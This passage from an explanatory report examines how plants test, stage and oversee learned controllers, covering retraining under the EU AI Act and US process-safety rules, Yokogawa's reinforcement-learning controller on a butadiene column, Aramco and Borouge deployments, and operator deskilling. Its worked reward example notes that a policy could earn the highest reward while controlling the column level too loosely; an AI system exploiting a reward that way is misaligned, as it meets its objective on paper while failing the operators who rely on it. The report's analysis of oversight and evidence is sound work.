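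A good argument against that second reading is that two networks can meet the same specification and still choose different setpoints in a condition nobody tested, whereas a valve's specification determines nearly all of its behavior. A cautious plant would therefore review the retraining procedure once as a change, state the bounds within which new models may differ, and start a new review whenever a model falls outside them. The rule's other deadlines don't help, because employers must revalidate the hazard analysis at least every five years, and daily retraining produces more than 1,800 models in that time.

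The European Union's AI Act addresses the problem more directly, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. A "substantial modification" of such a system requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows the system meets the Act's requirements. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the provider planned, assessed and documented them in the first conformity assessment and they stay within the limits of the risk assessment.

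A provider that makes that plan broad avoids later assessments but needs evidence for everything the plan allows. According to CERRE, routine retraining on fresh data of the same kind is a grey area, and as of June 2026 the European Commission had not yet published its guidelines on the question. If a plant's own engineers make a substantial modification, the plant becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

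CERRE also describes how updating one system can make another, unchanged system perform worse. In its example, a hospital's risk-scoring model gets a planned and accurate update, and a second system that sets alarm thresholds from those scores begins to perform worse. The same could happen to a chiller controller that takes its load forecast from another supplier's model, so the controller should also be revalidated whenever a model that feeds it changes.

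Many energy-saving controllers will never face the high-risk rules, which can apply to AI that is a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, provides that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A chiller plant that cools only shops appears to fall well outside the high-risk rules, but one that also cools a clinic is harder to judge.

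The amendment also delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI that is part of a product under EU safety law, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general application date did not change. Most high-risk systems already in service when the duties begin come under them only if their designs change significantly afterwards. That gives plants a reason to install a controller early and then leave its design alone, but whether retraining changes a design is again open to argument.

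| | US process-safety rule | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Processes with enough hazardous chemicals | High-risk AI systems |
| Changes that need no new approval | A replacement that satisfies the design specification | Changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance |
| Other changes | Written review, authorisation and staff training beforehand | A new conformity assessment, if the change is substantial |
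| Applies | Since 1992 | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

Under both laws, the plant's best course is to decide in advance how far a retrained model may differ, and to write it down.

### Does the evidence expire every night?

At each step, a plant gives a controller more authority because of its record so far. If the controller is retrained daily, that record comes from earlier models, so one could argue that the plant is trusting a model with no record of its own.

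The objection is wrong about part of the record. The clamps, the watchdog, the switch and the old rules don't change when the model does, so evidence about them stays valid until someone alters them. Response tests take little time, so software can repeat them for every model. Operators' experience with the controller also remains useful, as long as each new model behaves much like the last.

The objection is strongest for closed-loop behavior. Response tests of a 15-minute forecast cannot show whether the controller's corrections will cause growing oscillations, and good performance yesterday is only indirect evidence about today's retrained model.

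One reply is that the plant is validating the retraining procedure rather than any single model. In three months of alternate days, about 45 of BCOOLER's daily models ran each site, and the 9 and 13 percent energy savings are averages over all of them. Those averages are some evidence about the next model from the same procedure. But even 45 models without a failure would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 6 percent. Successive models also share almost all their training data, so they provide less evidence than 45 independent models would. The reply also requires the procedure to stay the same, and the BCOOLER team fixed software and adjusted limits along the way.

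Small daily changes can also add up. If a plant accepts any new model whose setpoints stay within 0.2 °F of yesterday's, then after 30 nights the setpoints could be 6 °F from those of the model that passed the full trial, with no model rejected. The heater's clamp had the same weakness when its band was centred on the current setpoint, and the remedy is again a fixed reference. The plant keeps the last fully tested model and compares each new model with it as well as with yesterday's.

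A plant can also stop retraining while it collects the evidence for wider limits, so that the evidence applies to the model still in use. Freezing the model for three weeks does little harm if the equipment and the weather are steady. When retraining resumes, any model that differs too much from the frozen one goes back to the tighter limits until it has its own record.

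## A butadiene column at ENEOS Materials: six months of review, then direct control

Since early 2022, a learned controller has adjusted two valves on a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, after six months in which operators entered its advice by hand. It controls less than BCOOLER, which ran two chiller plants on alternate days for three months, but it has run for much longer. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for the synthetic rubber in tyres, seals and hoses. The plant belonged to JSR Corporation until April 2022, when JSR sold its rubber business, which became ENEOS Materials, to the ENEOS group. Yokogawa, which also supplied the plant's DCS, developed the controller and has since used the same algorithm elsewhere, including at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. Nearly all the published information about the column comes from these companies.

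### A job that operators still did by hand

Butadiene boils at almost the same temperature as the hydrocarbons it comes mixed with, so the column needs careful heating. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, an article by a Yokogawa vice president, describes two sources of heat: a conventional boiler, and waste heat from other processes, which is cheaper but varies in supply. More heat boils off more liquid, so any change in heating changes the liquid level, and a fluctuating level can spoil the product. Rain or snow can suddenly upset the balance. According to Control Global, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the level steady while using as much waste heat as possible.

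In *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer story on the website of the supplier, Yokogawa, the plant's staff say they had tried and failed to automate the valves with the DCS and with advanced process control, which includes MPC. Yoshiro Sakura, a production-technology manager at ENEOS Materials, said in a 2026 talk that the company did not want to replace PID or advanced control where they already worked well. It looked for a process that still needed frequent operator action and had useful data, a clear control objective and a real effect on stability, quality and energy use.

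Staged authority also suits a job that operators already do by hand. Operators were already setting both valves every 15 minutes, so entering the controller's values instead took little extra work, whereas Google's operators found that carrying out recommendations took too much effort. The 15-minute interval suggests that the column drifts slowly enough for people to control it by hand. If the controller failed, an operator would have some time to step in and would know the task. Some mistakes were also recoverable, because off-specification product could be refined again. A casebook from METI, the Japanese economy ministry that subsidised the project, lists the energy this takes among the costs the controller could cut.

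The casebook lists the controller's expected labor saving as about 70 person-days a year. At eight hours a day, that is roughly one minute for each of about 35,000 adjustments. Most of the financial benefit therefore had to come from steam and product quality.

Because the companies chose a job that operators did by hand, the results compare the controller only with people. They have published no details of the failed attempts at conventional automation. A well-built MPC system that used outdoor temperature as a measured disturbance might have worked too.

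### How FKDPP learns

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018 from a method for training robots. The companies have not published the reward they used for the column, but a simple version would be

$$r = -(L - L^*)^2 - w\,S$$

where $L$ is the level in percent, $L^*$ is its target, $S$ is the steam flow in tonnes an hour, and $w$ sets how much steam matters. With $w = 10$, saving a tonne an hour is worth as much as a level deviation of $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2 percent, costs. With $w = 30$, it is worth a deviation of 5.5 percent, which is outside the ±5 percent range in which the plant runs the column. A policy could therefore collect the highest possible reward and still control the level too loosely. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute calls the design of the reward the key to reinforcement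 learning in Yokogawa (2023), a press release.

The *kernel* part helps with large numbers of sensors. It estimates how good a move is in a new state from what happened in similar states. A common measure of similarity between two sets of readings $x$ and $x'$ is

$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical readings and falls towards 0 as they differ. Comparing 10,000 stored states with one another takes 100 million such values. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020), which presents a variant of the algorithm, uses an approximation called Fast-food. It replaces the comparisons with a fixed number of random features that a computer can calculate quickly. With 1,000 features, the algorithm works with a table of one million values however many states it has seen.

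The *factorial* part of the algorithm handles each valve separately, which leaves fewer options to assess. If ten valves can each open a little, close a little or stay put, they have $3^{10}$, or 59,049, joint moves, but only 30 individual ones. The Yokkaichi column has two valves, with nine joint moves and six individual ones, so it hardly needed this part.

*Dynamic policy programming* limits how far the policy changes after each round of learning. In essence, it multiplies the old probability of each move by a factor that depends on the move's estimated value $Q$:

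$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)\, e^{\eta Q(x,a)}}{\sum_{b} \pi_{\text{old}}(b \mid x)\, e^{\eta Q(x,b)}}$$

Suppose a valve's three moves are equally likely, and one noisy trial makes opening it look one point better than the other two. With $\eta = 0.5$, the chance of opening rises only from 33 to 45 percent, whereas an algorithm that always chose the highest estimate would open the valve every time. If the next trial gives the opposite result, the chance falls back to 33 percent. Random errors therefore tend to cancel out, which is one reason the method can learn from few trials.

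Yokogawa says that about 30 trials are usually enough. All of this training took place on a simulator, so the low number saves development time but does not make the column safer. Each trial can also contain many decisions, since even one simulated day at 15-minute intervals has 96. The count may leave out earlier runs with worse settings. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* notes that much of the time in setting up such algorithms goes into tuning by trial and error. In Chemical Processing's podcast *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan says a typical project takes one to two years because of the testing needed before a controller gets near a plant.

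The papers on the algorithm cited in Yokogawa (2022), the press release on the first trial, both deal with a simulated vinyl acetate plant and give no results for a real column. Before Yokkaichi, Yokogawa had also tested FKDPP on a training rig with three water tanks.

### Training, review and six months of manual entry

The project began in August 2020. Control Global reports that the team built its simulator from actual plant data, while Yokogawa's 2022 release says it came from the plant's design information. Both could be true if engineers built the model from the design and then adjusted it to the data. Like Evonik's simulation, a simulator based on design information avoids the confusion of cause and effect in plant records. Yokogawa's newer method loses some of this advantage because AI software generates the simulator from two years of process history, according to PTQ's *Refining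 India 2025* (2025).

石油コンビナート等災害防止3省連絡会議's *信頼性評価実用例概要（7例）* (2021), a document from three Japanese government bodies responsible for industrial safety, describes the design as of March 2021. The developers trained the policy only on simulated data and tested it on a year of real plant data. Its output had to stay within the equipment's safe operating range, and an operator judged each proposal from experience before acting on it. The column is one of seven worked examples of official AI reliability guidelines that the document summarises. According to Yokogawa's customer story, two people who helped set up the project, one from each company, had sat on the committee that wrote those guidelines. The project therefore followed a documented method, but the document isn't an independent test.

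Engineers used the year of plant data to check whether the policy's outputs were stable and what it would have done during past problems. As in shadow mode, they could not see how the column would have responded to its actions. They also reviewed the policy's actions, safety and likely energy savings, and went back to training if its behavior was hard to explain or its benefit unclear.

This demanding condition probably removed some moves that exploited simulator errors, but it may also have removed good moves that the engineers did not understand. The companies don't say how many times the team retrained the controller or who decided whether an explanation was good enough.

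The policy then advised the operators for six months, and they typed the values they accepted into the DCS. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, six months allow about 17,500 comparisons between the policy's choice and an operator's. The team used live data to check whether the process was stable, whether veteran operators were satisfied with the instructions, and whether the product met its specification, which a shadow run could not have shown.

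Even a six-month advisory stage can test a controller that acts less often than it will under direct control. According to the 2021 document, the project aimed for finer adjustments than operators make by hand. If the policy moved the valves every minute once it had direct control, the manual stage had tested it at a much longer interval. In the earlier two-controller example, a difference like that hid an instability. The companies have not published the interval for either stage, and they describe no stage between manual entry and direct control in which operators approved the policy's moves.

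### Thirty-five days and several phone calls

On 17 January 2022, the policy took direct control. It wrote valve settings, whereas most supervisory controllers write setpoints for a loop underneath, so there was probably no base-layer loop to hold the level if the policy failed, and the plant depended on operators to take over the valves. Rule-based limits restricted the policy's output, and the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. Yokogawa said in its 2022 release that the team had planned its response to malfunctions of the AI system, but did not describe the plan.

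According to Chemical Processing, the companies decided in advance that the column had to run for at least 30 days entirely under the AI's control before a scheduled maintenance shutdown. Because they had set this target beforehand, they could not simply stop the trial when the results looked good. The column ran for 35 days, or 840 hours, until the shutdown on 21 February. Sakura reports no manual takeover and no off-specification product.

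The pass mark is a weaker test of whether the policy controlled the column better than people had. Chemical Processing notes that the process already made good product most of the time, apart from occasional brief upsets. One clean month in winter is therefore weak evidence that the policy improved quality, and 840 hours of operation can rule out only fairly frequent failures.

In the customer story, a plant staff member recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of, even after six months of its advice. Under direct control, the policy may have reached states that never came up while operators entered its values. Or operators may have declined its most unusual recommendations, and so first seen the results of those moves in January.

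The calls also affect what "no manual takeover" means. Operators could switch the AI off at any time, but some called to ask first, and the run continued. The staff member doesn't say what answer they got. Nobody stopped the controller, but some operators evidently thought about it. A plant can avoid this ambiguity by telling operators in advance that they don't need permission to stop the controller, and by logging each time they want to stop it.

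### A year of weather and a new version

After the shutdown, the trial continued for about a year, during which the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C and the feed changed from day to day. Yokogawa's 2023 release reports stable levels and good product throughout, and announces that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller. According to Sakura, by 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years without problems related to the model.

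The year covers the seasons that the first trial missed. It is less clear whether it counts as evidence for a single model, because Yokogawa's accounts are hard to reconcile. In its customer story, Yokogawa says that it modified the model using data from the plant and that the new, more stable version went into operation in April 2022. In its 2023 release, it says that "the same AI control model could remain in use" after modifications to the plant during a routine shutdown. Both accounts seem to refer to the same shutdown. Perhaps "the same model" means the same design with new training, but the claim that the model withstands changes in the plant depends on whether it was retrained. Neither account describes the checks that the April version had to pass before it was given control.

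When Yokogawa interviewed the plant's staff, they were also working on another model. They wanted to hold the level within about ±2 percent of its target, compared with ±5 percent at the time, and planned to return to the existing model if the new one failed.

### Forty percent of which steam?

According to the 2023 release, the controller cut steam use and the resulting carbon dioxide emissions by 40 percent compared with manual control. A footnote defines the baseline as "the amount of steam previously used to maintain the liquid level", which may be all the steam the column used or only part of it. For example, if the column used 10 tonnes an hour and 4 went to holding the level, a 40 percent cut in the smaller amount would save 1.6 tonnes an hour, or 16 percent of the total.

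The 40 percent saving counts only steam, so the column may have used as much heat as before. Suppose it needs 10 units of heat, and operators took 5 from waste heat and 5 from steam. If the controller takes 7 from waste heat and 3 from steam, steam use falls by 40 percent but total heat use stays the same. The plant as a whole saves 2 units if the extra waste heat would otherwise have gone unused, and less if other equipment could have used it.

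The supply of waste heat also depends on how hard the other units run, so steam use could have fallen in a busy year under any controller. Gopalakrishnan says that the customer calculated the 40 percent figure itself. The companies do not say which period of manual operation they used as the baseline, or whether they adjusted for feed, weather or waste-heat supply. Alternating weeks of manual and automatic control, much as the chiller trials alternated days, would have settled most of these questions, and in 2022 the operators were still in practice at running the column manually.

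### Was it a world first?

The 2022 release claims the first case of AI directly controlling a chemical plant, based on Yokogawa's own survey. The claim covers only AI that directly changes a manipulated variable, such as a valve position. The 2023 release claims the first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant, based on a search of public sources by the research firm IoT Analytics. That search could not have found systems that their owners kept private. European Rubber Journal's *ENEOS Materials* attributes the claim to the companies, while Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant* (2022) repeats the trial's results without adding independent data.

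The broad claim is doubtful, because vendors were selling neural-network versions of MPC two decades earlier and Google's learned controller was directly changing cooling settings by 2017. The 2021 government document also describes a parallel project by the refiner ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks, in which the software would send its output straight to the plant. That system used supervised learning, however, and the document describes its design without reporting a run. The narrower claim, that this was the first reinforcement-learning policy to set valves in a chemical plant for weeks at a time, has no obvious counterexample in the public record.

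### Records that would make the case stronger

| Unpublished record | What it would help to answer |
|---|---|
| Recommendations that operators declined or changed | Which kinds of moves reached the column for the first time under direct control |
| The rule-based limits, and the time the policy spent at them | How much of the good behavior came from the limits |
| Changes to the limits since 2022 | Whether four years of service cover one level of authority or several |
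| Every model version and the tests it passed | Which model earned which part of the record |
| Hours with the AI switched off, and the reasons | Whether there were interruptions that the companies don't count as problems with the model |
| Level and steam use before and after | How much steadier the column became, and how much steam it saved |

The companies may already have much of this information. According to the METI casebook, the project included one system to monitor the state of the process and another to measure the controller's effect.

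## Gas plants, refineries and petrochemical units: wider authority, thinner evidence

The controller at ENEOS Materials sets two valves on one column. In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several agents built on the same algorithm, FKDPP, were controlling a whole gas-treating unit at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. Honeywell and the plastics maker Borouge followed in 2026 with AI for a control room. These systems cover more equipment than the one at ENEOS, but the companies have published much less about how they tested them.

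### Several agents on one gas-treating unit

Raw natural gas can contain carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulfide, which is poisonous. In an acid gas removal unit, the gas rises through a tower, the absorber, while an amine solution that binds both gases runs down through it. The loaded amine goes to a second tower, the regenerator, where steam heat drives off the acid gases, and pumps send the cleaned amine back. Circulating more amine than necessary wastes steam, because all of it has to be heated, while circulating too little leaves hydrogen sulfide in the product.

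Fadhili does this on a large scale. Energy Connects' *Aramco awards $7.7 billion contracts to add 1.5 bscfd of raw gas* gives its capacity as 2.5 billion standard cubic feet a day, which the contracts are meant to raise to as much as 4 billion. According to Aramco's *fadhili gas plant*, its six sulfur recovery trains should recover at least 99.9 percent of the sulfur. Meeting that target also depends on how steadily the amine section upstream runs.

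Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator of the plant, evaluated their reliability, and connected them to the plant's DCS so that its existing safety functions still applied. The agents then took over the unit section by section, in three phases, until they controlled its core process. Yokogawa does not name the valves or setpoints the agents control or explain how they coordinate. It also does not describe a period in which operators entered the agents' advice by hand, as operators did at ENEOS.

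The initial results were 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam, about 5 percent less power, a steadier process and far fewer manual interventions, even as the weather changed. Yokogawa gives no baseline or test length. "Amine usage" could mean the amount in circulation or the fresh amine that replaces losses. The steam figure depends on the feed, since gas with 10 percent less acid gas needs roughly 10 percent less amine and steam under any controller. Steam per tonne of acid gas removed would be a fairer measure. Some of the drop in manual interventions is to be expected, because the agents now make moves that operators used to make.

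The smaller power saving may come from the plant's design. At Fadhili, turbochargers use the pressure of the incoming gas to drive circulation pumps, so pumping less amine may save less electricity than it would elsewhere.

Yokogawa's chief executive said the results had "already exceeded expectations" while a detailed evaluation was still under way. More than a year later, no figures from that evaluation appear to be public. Waters, in *Yokogawa showcases AI-enabled autonomous technologies at ADIPEC*, covers the company's exhibit at the November 2026 energy fair in Abu Dhabi without mentioning Fadhili. An interview with a Yokogawa executive in *ADIPEC 2026* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, also covers the exhibit without mentioning Fadhili. The executive says human expertise remains essential.

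The agents' level of authority is also unclear. According to MEED's *Industrial AI drives a new era of value realisation* (2026), Aramco lets agents act autonomously within guardrails that include keeping a human in the loop. That could mean an operator accepts each move, as in operator-approved mode, or that an operator watches and can switch the agents off, which fits Yokogawa's account of direct control.

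### Staging by section and staging by authority

| | By level of authority | By plant section |
|---|---|---|
| What changes at each step | Who acts on the controller's output | How much of the plant the controller affects |
| What a good result shows | Operators can live with its moves, or its own loop is stable | It can run this section while people or older controls run the rest |
| What can stay hidden | Interactions with sections it doesn't yet control | Bad moves that a review would have caught, if each section goes straight to direct control |

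The data centre that Zhan and colleagues studied also widened its policy's control in steps. Its cooling units stand side by side and do the same job, so experience with four is a good guide to the fifth. Experience with one section of an amine unit is a weaker guide to the next, because the sections do different jobs and feed one another in a loop.

Suppose the amine returns from the regenerator 1 percent dirtier than usual, and whoever runs the absorber raises the amine flow by $g$ percent to compensate. The regenerator then has more amine to heat, and unless the steam rises to match, each extra percent of flow makes the next batch $h$ percent dirtier. After one circuit, the original 1 percent has become $g \times h$ percent.

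At the absorber, operators keep a margin and hardly change the flow, so $g$ is 0.1. The absorber agent has trimmed that margin and has to react strongly, so $g$ is 0.9. At the regenerator, operators raise the steam almost in step with the flow, so $h$ is 0.3. The agent there raises it less to save steam, so $h$ is 1.2.

| Absorber run by | Regenerator run by | Disturbance after one trip |
|---|---|---|
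| Operators | Operators | × 0.03 |
| Agent | Operators | × 0.27 |
| Operators | Agent | × 0.12 |
| Agent | Agent | × 1.08 |

Each agent could run for a year beside human operators without showing a problem. When both are in control, a disturbance grows by 8 percent each time it passes through the two of them, and doubles after about nine passes. Training the agents together in a simulator would reveal this growth if the simulator models the regenerator correctly, and Yokogawa may mean this kind of training when it calls the agents coordinated.

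Fallback also gets harder with several agents. Three agents that can each be on or off give eight combinations, but a three-phase rollout passes through only four: none, the first, the first two, and all three. If the third agent then fails, the plant returns to a combination it has run before, but if the first or second fails, it enters one it has never run. Operators can either switch all the agents off together, which leaves them much more to take over at once, or drill each of the missing combinations beforehand.

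Engineer Live's *AI agency* describes the three phases differently, apparently as training in a simulator, a stepwise rollout across parts of the unit, and then integration with the DCS. Taken literally, this order is odd, because agents can't control live equipment before they are connected to it. It would make sense if operators had entered the agents' values by hand during the rollout, but the article doesn't mention that. Yokogawa's own wording suggests that the phases were divided by plant section.

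A plant can combine the two kinds of staging. Once the absorber agent has direct control, the regenerator agent can start by advising the operators, then make moves that need approval. This lets engineers see how it responds to an absorber that an agent already controls. Taking three sections through all four levels requires twelve steps, so a plant would probably shorten some of them. Shortening the last section's steps would be a mistake, because all the agents interact only at that stage.

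### Neural networks in refineries and polymer plants

Neural networks were already helping to control refineries and polymer plants before 2025. In the neural-network MPC products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed two decades earlier, an optimiser still chose the moves within explicit limits. Engineers could therefore bring these controllers online, and operators could switch them off, much as they would any other MPC system.

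Polymer plants show why anyone would want a neural model. One reactor makes many grades of plastic in turn, and the same move can have a very different effect in each. Hydrogen, for example, makes some plastics flow more easily when they melt. Let $K$ be the true effect of one unit of hydrogen on this flow property and $K_m$ the effect in the controller's model. If the controller makes one full correction, $e/K_m$, and waits for it to settle, the error that remains is

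$$e_{\text{next}} = \left(1 - \frac{K}{K_m}\right) e.$$

Suppose a linear model uses $K_m = 2$ for every grade.

| Grade | True effect $K$ | Error after each correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiff | 0.5 | × 0.75 | Needs eight corrections to remove 90 percent of the error |
| Medium | 2 | × 0 | Correct at once |
| Runny | 5 | × −1.5 | Overshoots further each time |

A network that has learned all three effects corrects every grade at once, but it may have little data from the hours when the reactor is switching grades. During those hours, the surveyed product with a confidence index may fall back on its linear model. If that model has $K_m = 2$ and the reactor is making the runny grade, the fallback is the unstable controller in the last row.

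The formula also shows that corrections shrink the error only while $K$ is less than twice $K_m$, so a fallback model with $K_m = 5$ is stable for all three grades. It is very slow on the stiff grade, where each correction removes only a tenth of the error, but that is acceptable for a few hours. Engineers can also tighten the move limit.

Many recently announced AI systems for refineries are further removed from direct plant control. Computer Weekly's *Saudi Aramco deploys AI refinery system with Emerson* describes models that combine engineering equations with machine learning, which Aramco uses to plan production across several refineries. Engineers trained them on thousands of simulated cases calibrated with plant data, much as Evonik did for its butene column. The models first covered units that turn low-octane naphtha into petrol components, and Aramco is extending them to hydrocrackers.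 The plans affect which feedstocks a refinery buys and blends. They don't write setpoints, but their targets eventually reach the people and controllers that do.

The companies report prediction accuracy of up to 98.5 percent. Without a definition of accuracy, that figure is hard to judge. If a unit's product always has an octane number between 97 and 101, a model that predicts 99 every day is never off by much more than 2 percent, so it is about 98 percent accurate without using any data about the feed. The figure would be even less useful for judging a controller, which has to predict how changing the temperature will change the octane number.

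Aramco's Demulsifier Optimiser is harder to classify. In real time, it predicts the quality of crude oil and optimises the dose of a chemical that helps separate water from it. MEED's article mentions dashboards that support decisions, but not whether software or an operator changes the dose.

### Borouge: what was measured and what is potential

Borouge makes polyethylene and polypropylene at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi. On 7 January 2026, WAM (2026) reported that the company had completed a proof of concept for "AI-powered autonomous operations" with the automation supplier Honeywell, after trials in 2025. Zawya's *Borouge advances industry-first AI autonomous operations at ruwais facility* carries the company's announcement, with the same figures.

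| Claim | What the companies say about it |
|---|---|
| Efficiency up by as much as 20 percent | Results "indicate the potential" |
| Downtime down by 20 percent | Also potential |
| Operating costs down by as much as 15 percent | Also potential |
| Much lower energy use and emissions | Stated as a benefit, with no figure |
| Warnings 5 to 10 minutes before alarms | An average from several pilots, without a separate figure for Ruwais |
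| $575 million in value in 2025 | A target for all of Borouge's AI and digital projects together |

The warning time is the only measured item in the table. Borouge doesn't give the production unit, the length of the trial or the baseline for any of the percentages.

The downtime figure almost certainly comes from a calculation rather than a measurement. Suppose a unit has five unplanned stops a year and the AI prevents one of them. Because stops are rare and irregular, the unit would need to run for about 70 years with the system and 70 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, assuming stops occur independently. Pooling 20 similar units would still take three and a half years with the system and as long without it. The calculation is perhaps based on a list of past stops that engineers think the software would have prevented. Such a list can be useful, but only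 if it is published.

Borouge also stresses that the trial took place in a live production environment. This doesn't establish that the software changed anything, because shadow mode uses a live plant too.

In June, Honeywell (2026) introduced the product behind the trial, Experion Cognition, with sales to begin in the third quarter. It makes "recommendations and automated decisions", and its agents act on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal situations. That sounds like more than advice. However, Honeywell doesn't list any setpoint or valve that the software may change, the limits on those changes, or the cases in which an operator has to approve them. An "automated decision" could be any of the following:

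- choosing which of several alarms to show first, which writes nothing to the process
- preparing a new setpoint for the operator to accept
- writing the setpoint itself, inside clamps
- starting a prepared sequence, such as reducing the feed to a reactor.

The fourth could do harm much faster than the third. The platform is part of Honeywell's DCS network, so its commands have a short path to the valves. What the software may do depends mainly on permissions that the companies haven't described. A buyer would also need to know whether the watchdog and fallback run on hardware that keeps working if the AI software crashes.

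Jim Masso, who heads Honeywell's process automation business, says the product "brings autonomous control rooms into production", but the same announcement describes Borouge as still working to "further demonstrate the potential" of autonomous operations. Honeywell's claim of a first for the petrochemical industry needs a narrow definition to hold, because a learned controller had by then been running a butadiene column in Japan for four years. Honeywell's footnote for the claim cites Borouge's announcement.

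### Port Arthur: an assistant that only warns

The Operations Assistant, a component of Experion Cognition, has a simpler job at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. BIC Magazine describes a pilot on the delayed coking unit, which heats the heaviest part of the oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. The assistant warns operators of trouble before an alarm sounds. It is meant to support their judgment, and they still make every control move. NCN Magazine's *Honeywell Unveils Commercial Launch of AI-Powered Control Room Assistant Following Successful Pilot* adds that the assistant uses language models to analyse live data and knowledge captured at the site, and that Chevron also took part in the pilots.

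At Port Arthur, the assistant forecast five potential events, an average of 12 minutes before the alarm. Two very different assistants could produce that result.

| In six months | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Events it forecast | 5 | 5 |
| Events it missed | 1 | 45 |
| False warnings | 4 | 200 |
| Average warning time | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |

More than half of A's warnings are right, but only one in 41 of B's. Operators would soon stop reading B's messages.

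The 12-minute average is also questionable. If an operator acts on a warning and the alarm never sounds, nobody can time the interval between the two, so the average comes either from events that triggered an alarm or from an estimate of when one would have sounded. The refinery could avoid this by logging the warnings for a few months without showing them to operators. Shadow mode is a much better test of an assistant than of a controller, because a forecast doesn't affect the plant unless someone acts on it.

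False warnings matter much more if the software acts on its own forecasts, as Experion Cognition's agents may do. As long as operators decide, a false warning takes only some of their attention. Suppose preventing an event saves $50,000 and an unnecessary intervention costs $2,000 in lost production. If software acted on every warning and always succeeded, A would gain $242,000 in six months, while B would lose $150,000.

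### Evidence that comes from the seller

Most of the many articles about Fadhili and Borouge repeat a few company announcements. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* reprints Yokogawa's text almost word for word. Engineer Live rewrites it and drops some of the caution. Yokogawa defines its autonomous control AI as able to handle new situations "to a certain extent", whereas Engineer Live says the agents' ability to adapt to such situations gives them "the robustness required for mission-critical energy applications". Engineer Live also says they find control strategies "without predefined models", although they learned on a simulator, which is a model of the plant.

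| | Fadhili | Borouge | Port Arthur |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software may change | The process directly, through unnamed variables | Unclear | Nothing |
| Limits on its moves | Existing safety functions, no clamps or move limits given | None described | Not needed |
| Baseline and length of test | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Product quality during the test | Not given | Not given | Not relevant |
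| Times operators switched it off or overruled it | Not given | Not given | Warnings ignored: not given |

The companies have commercial reasons to keep some of this private, but they could publish a useful report using only ratios, without revealing valve positions or production rates. For example, a plant with two parallel gas-treating trains could put an agent on one and leave operators on the other. Suppose steam use per tonne of acid gas then falls by 14 percent on the agent's train and by 6 percent on the operators' train, perhaps because of the weather. The agent's own effect is a reduction of about 8.5 percent, since 0.86 divided by 0.94 is 0.915. After a few months, the plant can switch the agent to the other train to check that the first wasn't simply the better one.

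Introducing agents one plant section at a time also allows this kind of comparison, with the sections that don't yet have an agent as the reference. The comparison is weaker in an amine unit, because an agent on the absorber changes conditions in the regenerator.

None of the announcements mentions an abandoned trial, a rejected model or a serious mistake by the software. That is weak evidence that such things are rare, because companies have little reason to publicize them. The public record can't show how often these projects fail, since it doesn't include the number that started. Companies could easily fix this by announcing each trial's length and pass mark before it begins, then reporting the result either way. The companies behind the butadiene column set a 30-day target in advance, but the public learned of it only after the column had met it.

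## Simulated plants: what happens to operators when the controller is in charge

Yokogawa lists fewer manual interventions among the benefits of its agents at Fadhili, but each avoided intervention would also have given an operator a few minutes of practice. Most fallbacks end with a person at the controls, so the right to switch a controller off helps little if no operator can still run the plant. Most of the evidence on whether operators keep that ability comes from experiments on students with simulated plants.

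### The jobs that automation leaves behind

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave operators the rest, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Taking over is the hardest part of the job, and the automation removes the everyday work that would have prepared operators for it.

Operators who stop controlling a plant by hand first lose the finer skills, such as judging how strongly to correct and how long to wait. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner makes it oscillate around the target. Bainbridge argues that someone who has only watched for a long time may be a beginner again. In the earlier two-controller example, an operator who corrects too strongly and doesn't wait for the last correction to take effect behaves like the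 unstable controller. The operator also can't easily tell whether the original fault or the corrections are causing the swings.

Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge writes that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In the heater example, the operator had four minutes between the alarm and the clamp.

Operators can't reliably supervise a controller just by watching it. Bainbridge cites research showing that even motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens, and notes that people asked to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An operator also can't check the computer's decisions as it makes them if the plant bought it because it weighs more factors than a person can.

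Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. Suppose soot raises the fuel needed to hold the heater at 360 °C by 1 percent a week, starting from 80 percent of the maximum. The control loop adds fuel and keeps the temperature flat for 22 weeks, until the fuel valve is fully open and the temperature starts to fall. An alarm set to sound when fuel use was 5 percent above what the feed rate should require would have sounded in the fifth week.

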